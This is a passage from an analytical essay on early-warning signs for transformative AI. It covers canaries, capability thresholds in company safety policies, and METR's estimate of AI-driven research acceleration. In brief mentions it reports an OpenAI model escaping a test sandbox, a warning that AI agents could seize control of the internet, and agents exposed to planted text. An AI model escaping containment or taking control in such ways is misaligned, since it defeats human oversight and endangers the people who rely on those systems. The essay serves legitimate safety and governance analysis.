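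In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm solves this social problem. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so people can walk out without embarrassment. He argues that AI milestones will only ever be like the smoke, and that people will dispute each one.

One reason is that people are bad at judging how hard a task is for a machine. The first impressive tasks AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so critics can always say that a success shows the task was easy. That argument was largely right about chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov with methods that didn't generalise. It also fits the Winograd schemas, but it is much weaker for conversation, since the systems that learned to converse also learned to code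 and diagnose. Yudkowsky similarly took AlphaGo more seriously than Deep Blue because AlphaGo's techniques were more general.

He also doubts that experts know which milestones are near. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. One of the two answers he got was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. That prediction held until the two years ended, around the end of 2018. But by November 2019 the score had reached 90.1%, so the same prediction for three years would have been wrong.

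The smoke experiment is an imperfect analogy because Latané and Darley's students had a few minutes and didn't know each other, while AI researchers have had years to argue in public and many of them have good reasons for disagreeing. People also spoke up without waiting for agreement on a milestone. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. He warned that if companies did not spend more time on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. If the head of a leading AI company can say this in public, embarrassment is no longer the main obstacle to speaking up. But Yudkowsky also expected people to still be disagreeing near the end, and Veiga describes the warnings as reviving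 a long-running debate, so they did not work like a fire alarm.

One natural reply to Yudkowsky is that people can agree on an alarm beforehand. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying early warning signs of transformative AI and using them in its governance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey real fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so perhaps governments and companies could practise too. Agreeing beforehand is the right direction, but the Winograd challenge shows that an agreed test is not enough. The challenge had fixed questions and an obvious pass mark, and everyone accepted the scores, but its creators still concluded that passing meant much less than they had thought. Years earlier, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier had asked them whether a program's success would by itself convince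 them that it was intelligent. For an alarm to work, people would have to commit to a response as well as a test, and keep to it when the result looked less impressive than they had expected.

### How Etzioni read the same events

In the interview at the end of 2023, Etzioni called the past year "a wake-up call". He said that he and his colleagues had known something like ChatGPT was coming, but he didn't think any of them had anticipated how quickly and dramatically it would arrive. He was most surprised by the shift from narrow AI, which meant starting from scratch for each new application, to general tools. In 2020 he had relied on AI's narrowness to explain why victories at Go meant so little, but within four years that limitation had gone.

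Etzioni wanted strong regulation but did not call for off-switches. He was mainly terrified of what AI-generated misinformation would do to the 2024 elections, and he also worried about a few companies controlling the technology. In early 2026 he was still resisting grander claims about AI. When GeekWire asked him about Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman's view that AI is a new digital species, he answered that AI systems are "power tools, but still tools". But he called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a security nightmare, because the agents had access to private information and were reading text that anyone could have planted.

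By October 2026 Etzioni was discussing safeguards against AI that acts outside its instructions, in an *Etzioni on AI* column about his debate with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (Etzioni, 2026). The two disagreed about whether an OpenAI model's escape that summer from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Limiting access is quite close to the red lines that he had wanted in 2020 to postpone until a canary died.

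Etzioni does not appear to have declared any of his canaries dead, or to have replied directly to the objection that a fast takeoff could leave too little time. Kokotajlo had hoped that his response to the article would start a discussion between them. The apparent lack of a reply is a pity, because each of them could now cite developments since 2020 to support his view.

### How much warning there has been so far

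If the conversation canary died in November 2022, it had given about four years' warning by December 2026, when there was still no human-level AI in the strict sense of machines that outperform people at every task. This fairly counts in Etzioni's favour, because Kokotajlo had agreed in 2020 that substantive conversation would mean human-level AI was close. A defender of Kokotajlo could answer that four years is close if adequate safeguards take ten years.

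Four years is only a minimum for the lead time from conversation, which will be about five years if human-level AI arrives in 2027 and about 18 if it arrives in 2040. The lead time can't be known until people agree on when human-level AI arrived, and those who use the looser definition, AI that can do most economically valuable work, may date it years earlier than those who use the strict one. The canaries for doctors, driving and learning problems don't yet have an agreed collapse date either, so both the start and the end of their lead times are unknown.

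## Measurement: warning signs designed to leave time

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement and gave no method for finding better ones. A year after his article, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, tried to provide such a method in *Artificial Canaries* and described it as a prototype.

### Choosing canaries from a map

Cremer and Whittlestone start from the idea that abilities build on one another. In AI, for example, a few general training techniques led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. If the abilities AI still lacks also build on one another, the ones that many others depend on should give the earliest warning.

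Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps. First, experts list milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers where their everyday methods fall short, and asking psychologists which human capacities machines lack. The two advise against asking machine-learning researchers what human-level AI requires, since that isn't their expertise. Next, the experts draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Finally, they pick as canaries the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the way to something important.

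To illustrate this for human-level AI, they used Cremer's interviews with 25 experts, from fields including computer science and neuroscience, about the main limitations of machine learning. But they drew the map by themselves, without the group discussion that they considered the point of the method, and they called it far from definitive. It produced three candidate canaries:

- *Disentangled representations*: AI breaks what it takes in into separate, abstract parts that it can recombine.
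- *Flexible memory*: AI stores knowledge, recognises when it applies and revises it, so that it can keep learning.
- *Positing unobservables*: AI uses concepts that nobody can see in a scene, such as number or intention.

These are ingredients of intelligence rather than finished products like an AI doctor, so they should appear earlier, but they are also harder to observe. Anyone can see a car drive itself, but finding out whether a language model has disentangled representations takes a research project, and the researchers may disagree about the answer. On the map, grammar and mathematical reasoning both depend on that first canary. Language models have since become good at both, so either they developed disentangled representations without anyone raising the alarm or the map was wrong.

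Cremer and Whittlestone's method assumes some time lag between milestones, but they concede that sometimes "unlocking a 'canary' capability could lead to very rapid progress". This is the most important limitation for a fast takeoff, and it may be worse than they suggest, because the third step of their method favours such capabilities. A milestone with a dozen outgoing arrows counts as a good canary because reaching it helps with a dozen others at once.

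They offer two remedies. One is to set a low threshold for what counts as a canary, since they would rather waste some effort on false alarms than miss a real one. Suppose that responding to an alarm does a fiftieth as much harm as ignoring a true one. Then responding is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 2%. But at that threshold most alarms could be false, and people who have sat through a dozen false alarms will be slow to respond to the next one. A low threshold therefore lengthens the lead time but probably also the recognition delay.

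Cremer and Whittlestone's other remedy, which they leave to future work, is to add timescales to the map. Suppose AI must complete two chains of milestones to get from a canary to human-level AI, one taking three years and the other five. The canary then gives at least five years' warning. If AI doubles the pace of research, the five-year chain takes two and a half years, so somebody would have to keep revising the estimates as AI improves. They also worry that a good map could speed up AI progress by showing researchers what to work on.

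### Thresholds with a safety margin

AI companies have tried a more practical version of this idea in their safety frameworks. A company names dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards each would require. It then tests its models repeatedly and tries to act while they are still some way short of those capabilities. This improves on Etzioni's canaries because the company chooses its response, as well as its tests, before any warning appears.

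Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic also set a sixfold safety buffer, so that a test would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. The buffer was measured in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms.

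How much time that buys depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts

ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years,

or about ten months. If progress goes twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts five months. Now suppose that the company tests every three months. A model could enter the buffer just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, which leaves about seven months in the first case but only two in the second. Doubling the speed of progress takes away more than two-thirds of the usable warning.

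Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, it required an argument that its models were far enough from each threshold. The current policy, in effect since July 2026, has no fixed buffer either. Anthropic writes only that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger weaker safeguards.

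Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic still says it will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs the time to match them. Neither condition looks likely to hold soon.

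Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, since one company's pause might let a less careful one take the lead. But if a company can revise its response as a threshold approaches, outsiders who know what it will measure still can't know how it will act, and thresholds lose much of their advantage over canaries.

### An alarm for faster AI research

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy directly addresses recursive self-improvement. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must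 seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This threshold is a much better canary for a fast takeoff than an AI doctor, because it measures what would shorten the warning. Anthropic admits it has been hard to define, and revised it in April and July 2026. Since the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if AI does a large part of the research but something else keeps overall progress level. That could hide a good deal of automation until the other obstacle goes away.

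The threshold has already had its first real test. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, criticised Anthropic's first risk report for inadequately supporting its conclusions about automated research. METR thought a staff survey on the models' usefulness provided little evidence, and that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

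In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the models scored too well for the tests to register improvement (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the private version that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible, and that METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the threshold was much further away.

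Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of its filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met. It based that decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

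So an alarm can go from "not yet" to "yes" in three months. This one may also have been late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise it, even though it was looking for the signal and had all the data.

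Anthropic deserves some credit for counting expected progress, which lets it act before benchmarks show that progress, but in November it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for keeping records of all critical AI development, having AI search them for threats, doing ambitious security research and systematically testing its models' behaviour, but none of these measures requires it to slow down.

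### Two years' progress in one

The best public evidence on the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

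Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

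METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress has risen to 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

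Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The remaining estimates all show some acceleration, so the acceleration is probably real. Its size is much less certain, and so is the connection between scores on well-specified tasks and ability in the wider world.

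The estimate could imply very different lead times. In the worked example, human-level AI was ten years of research away at the old pace. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, that research takes a little over five years. If the pace starts there and doubles every year, it takes 2.2 years. A single year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which is happening.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the second possibility deserves more attention. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that doubling the pace of overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In Anthropic's own example, computing power and better algorithms each supply a threefold gain in a year, for a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Computing power would still supply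 only a threefold gain, so algorithms would have to supply a 27-fold gain, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra then assumes that labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K) matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(LK). If K is no larger than it would otherwise have been, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she guesses that the necessary speedup is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

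Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year if better AI speeds up researchers further and they build better AI sooner. It depends on this feedback continuing to strengthen, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the feedback. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If close observers can be this wrong about a single year, the timescales on a map of milestones will probably be wrong too.

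### Freelance work and simulated networks

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced it to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for two other leading models.

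Those last two figures show how a safety buffer can fail. If a government had set its alarm at 25% and expected serious disruption to begin at 40%, one model would have crossed both lines on the same day, despite the buffer of 15 percentage points. The index shows that the time between two scores can be very short, but it doesn't give a date for human-level AI, since the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones AI can already do.

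In cyber security, a warning came before the capability was confirmed. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never beaten it.

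The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. Even so, progress from the easy network to the hard one took less than eight months.

OpenAI had its own warning in August, when it first could not rule out that its AI had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Cremer and Whittlestone recommended this kind of low threshold, which is met when a capability can't be ruled out, even if it hasn't been proven. The institute's result came between three and four months later. By then OpenAI had rated both models Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public with safeguards in place. OpenAI had responded to the warning by restricting what its models would do for users, but it had kept releasing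 more capable ones.

Whether that was enough warning depends on how well the safeguards work, which a test with the safeguards off can't measure. Three or four months is a reasonable amount of time for an AI company to add filters and monitoring to a product, but it is very little for the hospitals and water companies that might be endangered and would have to replace old software.

### Unreleased models

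Published measures also tend to detect progress late, because AI companies use their best models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. Mowshowitz observes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when the internal models are included. An AI that mainly speeds up research inside the company that built it might not be visible to anyone else, so it may no longer be reasonable to assume, as Etzioni could in 2020, that people would notice a canary.

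Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. It must also seek an outside review when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, possibly well after it has started using the model. If research were moving at twice its old pace, the 30 days alone would allow as much progress as two months did before.
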